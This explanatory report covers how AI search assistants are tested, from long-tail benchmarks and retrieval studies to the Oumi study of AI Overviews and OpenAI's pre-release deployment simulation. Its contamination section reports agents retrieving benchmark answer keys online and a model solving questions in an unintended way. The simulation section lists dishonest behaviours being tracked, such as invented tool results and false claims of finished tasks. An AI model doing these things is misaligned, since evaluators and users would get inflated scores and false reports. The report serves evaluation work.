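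Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave undesirable answers in July 2025 when users asked for its surname, a question that has no answer. xAI had unveiled it the day after an earlier version of Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in antisemitic posts (The Intercept, 2025). xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about those posts (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI described a related problem with the question "What do you think?" The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. The company changed the model's instructions to deal with both problems.

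Grok has no surname, so none of the many web pages about it could give a true one, and more searching wouldn't have helped. The meme was only about a day old when Grok 4 appeared. A week earlier, the same question would have brought up other pages, so a tester could have asked it and seen nothing wrong.

### What models remember about rare subjects

When a subject is rare, models are worse at both recalling facts about it from training and retrieving information about it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), an early study of recall, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were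 about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

The researchers found that people answering the same kinds of questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on those about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. They also trained a smaller model twice, once on the full collection of documents and once without those relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell greatly on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. The number of documents therefore does seem to affect what a model learns, at least for facts that were well covered.

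In a study from the same period, Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects of widely varying popularity. They used popularity on Wikipedia instead of document counts and reached much the same conclusion, that accuracy closely follows popularity and that retrieval helps with less popular subjects.

Later models answer more questions correctly, but their accuracy still falls as subjects become less popular. *KERAG* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 61.3% of the *Head-to-Tail* questions on head subjects, 51.7% on torso subjects and 37.6% on tail subjects.

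Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, found an even steeper slope. They manually checked 700 sentences from models' answers and counted how often the two main things in each sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. When the count was zero, 24% of sentences were correct, against 81% when it was 20 or more. But Kandpal and colleagues counted the true answer, while Fan and colleagues counted whatever pair the model had put together, so a count of zero can mean either that the fact is rare or that the model has connected two unrelated things. The figures are therefore better evidence that such counts can help detect errors than that rarity causes them.

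A model can be less accurate on rare subjects without giving many more false answers. *KERAG* reports that on questions from CRAG, a benchmark from Meta, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 40.1% on popular (head) subjects to 26.6% on rare (tail) ones, while its rate of wrong answers rose only from 8.6% to 9.6%. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from questions it did not answer, which rose from 51.3% to 63.8%.

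### What search adds

Search should help most with rare subjects, where models' memory is weakest. Kandpal and colleagues tested the ideal case by giving models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. With an ordinary keyword search, the gains were still largest for rare facts, but the search was slightly worse at finding the right page for them.

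In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this on 4,409 questions, using stored web pages and a simulated database of facts. They built 1,984 of the questions from such a database, with almost equal numbers about head, torso and tail subjects. Their truthfulness score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. GPT-4 Turbo without search scored 21% on head subjects, 11% on torso and 8% on tail. Simple retrieval raised the torso score by 7 points and the tail score by 6, but lowered the head score by 4. The gap between head and tail shrank from 13 points to about 3, partly because answers about well-known subjects got worse. The researchers blame the worse answers on irrelevant pages that distracted the model.

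Yang and colleagues also estimated that 50 pages of web results contained the answer for 93% of the questions that people had written and 74% of those built from the database. They connect the difference to their experience that web search finds less about torso and tail subjects. But some of the difference must come from the design, since they had asked the writers for questions that a web search could answer.

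Retrieval struggles partly because of how it compares texts. Older systems such as BM25 match words. Newer ones, called dense retrievers, turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close, so they can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, compared the two kinds on PopQA. In the table below, "rare" means the lowest of their three frequency bands and "well-known" the highest. Contriever is a widely used dense retriever, and RPDR is the researchers' version of it, trained further on questions about obscure subjects. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the answers.

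| Retrieval method | Answer in top 10 passages, rare | Answer in top 10 passages, well-known | Correct answers, rare | Correct answers, well-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 30.5% | 42.6% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% | 41.4% | 52.1% |

Contriever was much better than word matching for well-known subjects and worse for rare ones. When someone asked where John XIX was born, it returned a passage about John X of Antioch, a living church leader. Both names were so rare in the retriever's training data that it mostly matched "John". This kind of error is hard for a user to notice, because the page is real and the answer can be faithful to it.

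The extra training raised the share of rare questions with an answer in the top ten passages by 22 points, and the share answered correctly by nearly 12. A fair part of the problem can therefore be fixed, so testers shouldn't treat poor results on rare subjects as a permanent limit of the technology. But GPT-3.5 still gave the expected answer to only 41.4% of the rare questions. The other passages may have distracted it, or it may have worded right answers differently, which the researchers' strict matching would mark as wrong. BM25 also lowered accuracy on well-known subjects from 50.3% to 42.6%, much as retrieval did for head subjects in CRAG.

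Better sources can almost close the gap between head and tail questions. *KERAG* also tested its own method, which retrieves from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and got 75.4% of CRAG's head questions and 70.7% of its tail questions right. On the *Head-to-Tail* questions, it did slightly better on the tail (92.5%) than on the head (88.3%). However, CRAG's database contains the facts from which Yang and colleagues wrote its questions, while the open web may not contain the facts a question needs. The method also answered 18.1% of CRAG's tail questions wrongly, nearly twice GPT-4o's rate, because it declined to answer much less often.

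### Other languages

Most of this evidence is in English. CRAG contains no other language, and Kandpal and colleagues looked only at English performance, even for the multilingual model BLOOM. *RPDR* hints at the problems other languages might add. It reviews 50 questions on which its improved retriever still failed and finds that 72% involved names with complex structures or unusual characters, such as the Hungarian name Ernő Noskó. It suggests that plain word matching works better for these names.

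In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had serious accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

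The study shows that these problems aren't limited to English, but it can't isolate the effect of using a less common language because different journalists graded each language, and some may have been stricter. News is also one of the best-covered subjects in most countries. Someone who asks in Lithuanian about a rare disease could have a very different experience from someone who asks about last night's election, and the 45% figure doesn't describe either experience.

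### Building a long-tail test set

The most common method is to sample subjects by popularity. For CRAG, Yang and colleagues wrote question templates that each asked for one fact about a type of subject, such as a musician's first album, and left the name blank. They then filled the blank with equal numbers of popular, moderately popular and obscure names, and took the correct answers from the database. This method takes little effort and produces enough rare cases to compare with common ones.

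A set built this way covers only one or two of the five kinds of rarity. Everything in the database has at least one reliable record, so questions about eating rocks will never appear. The questions also reuse a few wordings, and most ask for a single fact, although *CoLoTa* (2025) extends the approach to questions that need commonsense reasoning about obscure subjects. A famous subject can also have little-known facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a subject and its answer rarely appeared together, the subject's popularity alone no longer predicted whether the model would be right. Sampling by popularity would put such a question in the head, where a tester expects few failures.

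The questions can also be faulty. Of the 50 failures that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 24% came from ambiguous questions and another 4% from answers that meant the same as the expected one. "Who is the creator of Finale?" could refer to an album or a song, but the answer key accepted only Madeon, a musician. Common names and titles are a particular problem in the long tail, where the question writer may not know of the other candidates. If flaws in the test cause more than a quarter of the failures, a small difference between two systems means very little.

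A company with a search engine can instead sample queries that occur only once or twice in its logs. These include misspellings, odd combinations and local references that a template leaves out. But a rare query is often an unusual wording of a common question, so the tester still has to sort the queries by subject. The queries also come without answers, and a grader may need an hour in a library to find one for an obscure query. The logs can be biased too. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that people stop asking unusual questions when they get poor answers. If so, questions about the subjects a system handles worst will gradually disappear from its logs.

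Researchers outside the company rarely have logs, so they need substitutes such as the social media posts that Robertson and colleagues used. Their model could also help find data voids for a test set, but it was trained on Google's banners, so it is likely to miss kinds that Google never flagged. Not every data void is worth testing. *Data Void Exploits* notes that a search for a random string may find nothing meaningful without any consequence. The useful test cases are plausible questions for which the search returns a bad page.

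For other languages, the quickest way to make a test set is to translate an existing English one. Scores are then easy to compare because every language has the same questions, but those are the questions English speakers ask. A translated set can have many questions about American sports and none about a local tax form. Native writers can supply the local questions, but this costs more, and the sets then differ in difficulty as well as language. A tester who wants both comparable scores and local coverage needs some translated questions and some written by native writers.

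Language models can also write variants of a query, which is the obvious way to look for gaps like the one the Guardian found. A few hundred rewordings of the liver question would take little effort to produce, and many would need no new answer key. Some would change the meaning slightly, so people have to check a sample. The larger risk is that a model writes queries that are easy for it. Something similar happened in *RPDR*, where the researchers kept only training questions that a second model could reconstruct from the retriever's numbers. This removed many of the complex names on which the finished retriever later failed. A test generator with the same weakness would leave out the hardest cases, and the resulting score would be misleadingly good.

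The average score on a test set with many rare queries doesn't reflect ordinary use. Yang and colleagues graded five commercial systems on CRAG, then reweighted the scores to match how often each type of question occurs in real traffic. Copilot Pro's truthfulness rose from 50.6% to 60.5%, while ChatGPT Plus's barely changed, from 41.5% to 41.8%. The weights accounted for types of question, such as comparisons and false premises, but not for the popularity of the subject, and adjusting for popularity could change the scores again. Reporting a separate score for each kind of rare query avoids choosing one set of weights and lets developers see whether failures come from wording, obscure subjects or missing sources.

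## Benchmark questions compared with what people ask

Reweighting CRAG's scores corrected only for the difference in the mix of question types between the benchmark and ordinary use. The benchmarks that developers most often cite for models with search also differ from ordinary use in that their questions are deliberately hard, have one short answer each and are asked outside a conversation.

### How the main benchmarks choose their questions

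OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 to test what language models remember. It has 4,326 short questions, such as what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025), each question needed a single answer that was supported by evidence and would not change over time. The questions also had to be hard for the best models of the day, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%, as *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

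Some of the original reference answers were wrong. For *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Google researchers filtered and edited the set down to 1,000 questions for testing models without search or other tools. Search makes questions like these much easier. In February 2026, AI Overviews got 91% of the SimpleQA questions right in a study described below.

BrowseComp, also from OpenAI, does require browsing. Its writers start from an answer and build a question out of obscure clues that lead to it. One of the 1,266 questions asks for the name of a school, from clues that include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Scores are now high. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led Steel.dev's leaderboard with 92.2%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. When each model worked as a single agent, Sol scored 90.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%.

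The search tool affects these scores too. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested four models with four search providers. The best combination, Opus 5 with Perplexity's search, scored 89.0%, with a margin of error of two to three points. A difference of a point or two at the top of the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

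Models also answer some BrowseComp questions from memory. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers took all tools away from six models and gave them four tries at each BrowseComp question. MiniMax M2.5 still found the answer to 44.5% of them. The researchers then had people write 335 new questions in the same style, each depending on an obscure fact less than 90 days old. Without search, all 11 models in this second test scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp.

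The new questions were no harder for people. Searchers who had to work at least two hours before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The models date from spring 2026 and ran in a plain test setup, so newer products may well do better on both sets. But a system that scores 90% on old facts could do much worse on recent ones.

Google's FACTS Search benchmark has 1,884 questions (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). People wrote 328 of them, and software generated the rest by linking facts from Wikipedia or Google's Knowledge Graph. One question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). Three people had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The researchers then removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.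 For two of the four groups of questions, they had already kept only those that a Gemini model failed even with search.

Every model in FACTS Search uses the same search engine, Brave, so the scores don't depend on which engine a company owns. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 83.8%, ahead of GPT-5 with 77.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.2%, but it declined to answer 16.9% of the questions. It was right on 88.2% of those it answered, slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models, so these scores don't show what current products can do.

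Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took selection for difficulty furthest in *SEALQA*. They wrote questions for which a web search brings up conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. For example, a question might ask how many times something has happened to date, when most pages on the subject are years out of date. They kept a question in the 111-question core set, Seal-0, only if five models all failed it across 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-4.1's score of zero on Seal-0 therefore results from this selection and is not a finding about the model.

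GPT-5, which was not one of the five, got 43.2% of Seal-0 right in 2025. On Seal-Hard, a broader set of 254 questions, it scored 63.8%. Five language-technology researchers tried 50 of the Seal-Hard questions, using Google and taking up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% and the best scored 64.0%, so careful people also get many of these questions wrong.

### What people ask

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected a very different set of queries for *Search Arena*. On a public website, users put their own prompts to two unnamed models with search and could vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, 11,650 people from 136 countries held 24,069 conversations. People who visit a site to compare chatbots aren't typical of the public, and they write more than someone typing a few words into Google, so the mix of queries is only a rough guide to what any one product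 receives.

Users asked for a fact in only 19.3% of the prompts. In most of the others, they wanted a synthesis of several sources, an analysis, a recommendation, an explanation, advice on how to do something, or a piece of writing. Few of those requests have a single right answer that a grader could look up. The factual prompts averaged 17.2 words, close to SimpleQA's 16.3, while the rest averaged 66.7. SimpleQA therefore resembles about a fifth of the prompts, at least in length and purpose. BrowseComp's questions average 103 words and are puzzles that few people would need to solve.

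Users continued past the first answer in 22.4% of conversations, usually to clarify something or ask a follow-up question. English accounted for 58.3% of the prompts, followed by Russian with 11.8% and Chinese with 7.0%.

The votes record what people like, which can differ from what is accurate. Longer answers won more often, and so did answers with more citations. To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check the citations claim by claim in about 800 conversations. In their statistical model, a positive number means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. The number was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

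This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some way the researchers didn't measure. But if users had been opening the links, irrelevant citations should have counted against an answer. Users were also fairly tolerant of answers written without search. When a model without search competed against models with it, users preferred the model with search 126 times and the one without it 90 times, with 99 ties. A developer who relied on such votes could easily reward answers for looking well sourced.

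### How each difference affects the score

Models usually answer ordinary factual questions correctly more often than benchmark scores suggest, because the benchmarks' makers removed questions that models found easy. This filtering can also distort comparisons between companies. Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini models could answer, and OpenAI used GPT-4's answers to select questions for SimpleQA, so each benchmark may be harder for models related to the one used as a filter. This effect should fade as newer models differ more from the old ones.

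The other differences probably raise scores. When a question has one short answer, the grader checks only that fact. An overview that gives the right year for the Marley museum and adds three false statements about the building still passes. In Search Arena, answers to factual prompts averaged 168 words and answers to requests for analysis averaged 393, which leaves more room for mistakes that a one-fact test would not count.

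Tests are also easier when the answers don't change. On Seal-Hard, OpenAI's o3 with search correctly answered 39.2% of the questions whose answers never change, but only 17.2% of those whose answers typically change within a year. Real users often ask about recent events. The New York Times described one case in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). A user asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the AI Overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death, just above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. A test limited to facts that stay fixed for years would not include this question soon enough to catch the error.

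Benchmark questions include all the context a system needs, but real prompts often leave some out. A follow-up such as "and for children?" can't be understood without the previous exchange, and a system that misreads the context can give a true answer to a question the user didn't ask. SimpleQA and BrowseComp contain no such cases, so a system's scores on them are probably higher than its accuracy in conversation.

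The effect of testing in English is less certain. On Seal-Hard, o3 correctly answered only 2 of the 14 English questions whose sources were in another language. Yet all 11 models in the *LiveBrowseComp* study scored higher on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp than on the original. The questions differ, so the Chinese set may be easier, and there is an enormous amount of Chinese content online to search. English-only tests are more likely to overstate how well a system works for users whose languages have little reliable content online.

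Finally, every question in SimpleQA, BrowseComp and FACTS Search has a valid answer, so these benchmarks don't test whether a system can reject a false premise. Search tends to make models worse at this, as the abstention tests described earlier showed. SealQA does include questions with false premises, but Seal-Hard has only 11 of them (4.3%). Of these, o3 got 3 right, but 11 questions are far too few to estimate its success rate.

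Nobody has measured all these effects on one system. Difficulty raises the error rate on a benchmark and most of the other effects probably lower it, so the rate could be higher or lower than on real queries.

### When the system finds the answer key

A model with search can also look up the test, because people post benchmark questions with their answers on sites such as Hugging Face, where researchers share data. Researchers at Scale AI named this problem in *Search time Contamination* (2025) and found answers online for tests including SimpleQA.

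In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system finds benchmark questions and their answers online while it is being tested. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open system from Alibaba that searches the web in many steps, on six medical benchmarks and examined everything it retrieved. They distinguished between search results that only pointed to a dataset or exam site, pages that contained the question without the answer, and pages that contained both. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the system opened a page with both the question and the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%).

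The system usually answered correctly after opening a page that contained the answer. On MedQA, another exam set, its tentative answer was correct in 8% of cases just before it opened such a page and in 90% one step later. Pages that contained only the question helped much less and were sometimes associated with lower accuracy.

The effect on the overall score was smaller. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated the score by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the system's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of contamination (20.8%), but that gap measures inflation only if the two sets were equally hard. The researchers found explicit answers for 3 of the 149 questions, so those leaks can't have added more than about 2 points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the 507 questions with leaked answers lowers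 the score from 87% to about 85%.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system from Google, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could barely raise its score. Leaks matter more on a test that the model would otherwise fail. All these benchmarks are medical exams, which study websites copy widely, so a general test may leak less.

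Test makers can reduce contamination by keeping questions private, as Google does with 994 FACTS Search questions. Developers can also search their own records for leaks. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 and flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right, and its BrowseComp score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. On this evidence, the choice of questions makes benchmark scores more unreliable than contamination does.

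### The Oumi and New York Times study

The most widely reported test of AI Overviews used SimpleQA. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building and evaluating AI models, to measure the overviews' accuracy. Oumi put the benchmark's 4,326 questions to Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. The newspaper reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, and that the share of correct answers with links that did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

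In one failure, the overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's museum opened, but it opened on May 11, 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post with no date for the opening, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. For Yo-Yo Ma, retrieval worked but the model misread the result. The overview linked to the hall of fame's website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

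*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes software that typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer. HallOumi++, an unreleased model that Oumi built for this purpose, checked whether the passages supported each claim in the overview. If no overview appeared, or a cited page didn't load, the software waited a minute and retried, up to several times.

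Those retries could make the overviews look worse than they are. Repeating a search until an overview appears could bring in some weaker ones that Google's filter would otherwise have withheld. A person who searches once and gets no overview sees no error. The size of this effect depends on how many questions needed a retry, which Webb does not report.

The sample was also smaller than 4,326. In the February run, Oumi analyzed only the 1,609 overviews whose links all led to specific passages it could locate. Of these, 1,472 were correct, and 842 of the correct ones had at least one unsupported claim.

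The rise from 37% to 56% is based on only 158 questions that had usable overviews in both runs. According to Webb's chart, the two percentages are shares of all 158 answers, not of the correct ones as the newspaper wrote. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%. That increase is about 30 more overviews and is unlikely to be chance. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about eight answers that could be chance.

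Oumi's standard for support was also strict. Oumi gave its grader only the linked passages with the page titles and addresses, so a claim that came from another paragraph on the same page would fail. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside those passages. Oumi found support for 67% of claims, compared with 89% in the study of trending queries by Xu and colleagues, who gave their grader the full text of the cited pages. The increase between the two runs is more informative than the level in either run, though it could partly reflect a change in how Google picks the passages.

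Google rejected the study. A spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said it had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to Webb, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about 3 points of each other. A 3-point difference would be a third of the 9% that Oumi counted as errors, so Google's objection to the answer key has some merit. But incorrect answers in the key can't account for most of the errors unless AI Overviews behave very differently from the Gemini models in that comparison.

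Google's point about what people search for is harder to answer, for the reasons above. But SimpleQA also leaves out breaking news, vague queries and questions with false premises, so the true error rate isn't necessarily lower. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google said AI Overviews are more accurate than the model alone because they draw on search results before answering.

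Oumi and Google both have a commercial interest in the results. Webb's post advertises Oumi's platform, and Oumi sells ways to check AI answers, so it benefits from a finding that they need checking. Google is defending its main product. Outsiders could repeat the accuracy test with a public benchmark and a public grading model, but they could not reproduce the results on support while HallOumi++ was unreleased.

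### From an error rate to hundreds of millions of wrong answers

The New York Times combined the study with Google's figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year and reported tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Chandler (2026) gave a figure of up to 225 billion a year, or about 600 million a day, in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*. The yearly figure follows if half of all searches show an overview and 9% of the overviews are wrong. TechSpot reported more than 57 million an hour, which requires an overview on every search and an error rate of 10%.

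All of these totals assume that overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on SimpleQA. But the two sets of queries differ greatly even in form, since every SimpleQA query is a full question and few of the trending queries are. Google returned an overview for 64.7% of the trending queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. The overall rate was 13.7%, which implies that only about 8% of the trending queries were questions and that they produced little more than a third of the overviews. Most overviews in that sample therefore answered a kind of query that Oumi never tested. The study of trending queries can't provide an error rate to replace the 9%, because it measured whether claims were supported rather than whether they were true.

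The share of searches that show an overview is just as uncertain, and it affects the total more. The table applies different shares to 5 trillion searches a year. Oumi found the 6% error rate in February on the 158 matched questions.

| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per day | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.4 billion | 57 million |
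| 50% | 9% | 616 million | 26 million |
| 50% | 6% | 411 million | 17 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 169 million | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 6% | 113 million | 5 million |

Replacing 50% with 13.7% cuts the total by a factor of 3.6, even though the overviews are just as accurate. At the lower share, about a third of all overviews would have to be wrong for the total to reach 616 million a day.

The 13.7% may be too low for Google as a whole, because Xu and colleagues' sample included a large share of sport and they ran all their searches from one place in the United States. A sample with more questions would produce more overviews. But at the rates they measured, about 73% of searches would have to be phrased as questions for half of all searches to show an overview. People mostly type keywords into Google, so an overview rate of 50% seems unlikely unless Google shows overviews much more often for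 everyday keyword searches than for trending ones.

The totals also depend on the grader, GPT-5. Comparing a short answer with a key is relatively easy for a language model, and a similar grader in the SealQA study agreed with people on 98 of 100 answers. If GPT-5 had wrongly failed 2% of all the overviews and made no other mistakes, the true error rate would be 7% instead of 9%. However, every row of the table undercounts errors in the overviews, because Oumi graded only the fact that the question asked for.

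Even the lowest row comes to more than 100 million wrong answers a day. But Google handles so many searches that even an error rate of 0.1%, with the lower share of overviews, would produce nearly 2 million wrong answers a day. The total is therefore a poor way to judge whether the overviews are good enough, and the error rate on real queries would be a much better one. Google can measure that rate because it knows which searches produced an overview and can have people grade a sample of them.

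## Testing on samples and replays of real conversations

Search companies were testing their systems on samples of real queries long before language models wrote the answers. They draw queries from their logs, run them through the system and have the results judged by trained raters. Google says its raters follow published guidelines and score pages for quality and for how well they meet the need behind a query. In side-by-side tests, raters see results from two versions of the system and pick the better set. Google uses the ratings to evaluate changes to its systems, but they don't directly affect any page's ranking.

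A modest sample can measure a common fault. If 5% of answers contain an error, a random sample of 2,000, which is few enough for people to grade, will usually estimate that rate to within one percentage point. But the same sample will contain only about ten queries of a kind that makes up 0.5% of traffic. A new version could get five more of those ten wrong and raise the overall error rate by just 0.25 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

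The result also depends on how the company draws the sample. Suppose a log of 1,000 searches contains one popular query that people typed 900 times and 100 others that they typed once each. The system answers the popular query correctly and gets 20 of the others wrong. The estimated error rate would be about 2% (20 of 1,000) in a sample of searches and about 20% (20 of 101) in a sample of distinct queries. The lower figure reflects what users experience, while the higher one is a better guide to how well the system handles rare queries.

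Comparing two AI answers is harder than comparing two lists of links. A rater can often tell at a glance whether a link looks useful, but has to check the claims in an answer to know whether they are true. Preferences also don't show how often answers are wrong, since the preferred answer can be wrong too. In Search Arena, answers with more citations tended to win votes even when the citations were irrelevant. Trained raters should do better if they have time to open the links.

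### Random, difficult and user-flagged conversations

A test set made of real conversations can give a very misleading error rate, depending on how the company chose them. It can pick conversations that earlier models handled badly, collect those that users flagged as wrong, or sample uniformly, so that each conversation has the same chance of selection. Only the uniform sample gives an estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

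OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, includes results from all three kinds of test set. OpenAI built the difficult set, "Challenging Prompts", around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of the difficult cases. OpenAI forecast a rate of about 0.07%, roughly 70 times lower, from a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations. The comparison with GPT-5.5 also differed between the two sets. The new model did slightly better on the difficult cases, where GPT-5.5 failed 5.6% of the time, but the uniform sample indicated a 40% increase in the rate, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

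A difficult set is still useful because it exposes many failures with few prompts. A developer can use it to compare versions with little testing and to check that an old fault hasn't returned. However, the set can become too easy. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all got perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so those prompts could no longer show any difference between them.

To test for factual errors, OpenAI uses conversations that users of earlier models flagged. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the specific error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

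The second result is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with no errors in common, and users flag all the first model's errors. On those 100 flagged questions, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 100, although they are equally accurate overall. A new model can therefore look better just because its errors differ from the old model's. To find out whether the new model has introduced errors of its own, testers need conversations that weren't selected for the old model's mistakes.

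Flagged conversations also leave out errors that users don't notice. A user will spot a false answer about their own employer but probably not one about an unfamiliar disease, especially if it cites a respectable website. These unnoticed errors may be more harmful than the flagged ones because users believe them.

OpenAI has kept using both selected sets for later models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a stronger warning that error rates on the flagged conversations are expected to be much higher than in production. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same two evaluations appear in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October.

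Even a uniform sample of conversations can misrepresent real use if the tester runs the model with unusual settings. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these account for the vast majority of usage. A model that reasons longer in the test than in the product could make fewer mistakes in the test.

### How deployment simulation works

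Before release, a model has no logs in which a company can count its failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a way around this by replaying recent conversations through the new model. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the method and results in detail.

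The researchers pick user messages at random from conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off right after the chosen message, call the part they keep the prefix, and have the new model write the next answer. Because the new model sees the earlier exchange, this also tests follow-up questions, which SimpleQA and BrowseComp leave out.

Next, the researchers run software over the new answers to find kinds of misbehavior they weren't already tracking. They finalize grading instructions for each kind, then have a language model label every answer. The share it flags is their forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model is released, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

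They measure the difference with the "symmetric multiplicative error", which is the larger rate divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5, and a perfect forecast scores 1. A ratio suits rare behavior better than a difference in percentage points, because rates of 1 and 30 in 100,000 are both close to 0%. To avoid dividing by zero, they calculate the rate for K cases in N answers as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

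The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had all let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts don't cover those.

They tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and answers that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

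### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes; the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They filed a first set for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved their software and filed a revised set on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

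The simulation did well at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with predictions from Challenging Prompts, which cover nine of the content categories. Over the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

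Three of the baseline's six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the baseline scores 7. The simulation still looks better, but most of its lead comes from one set of prompts that had become too easy. This is a weakness of selected prompts, though a developer could fix it by writing harder ones.

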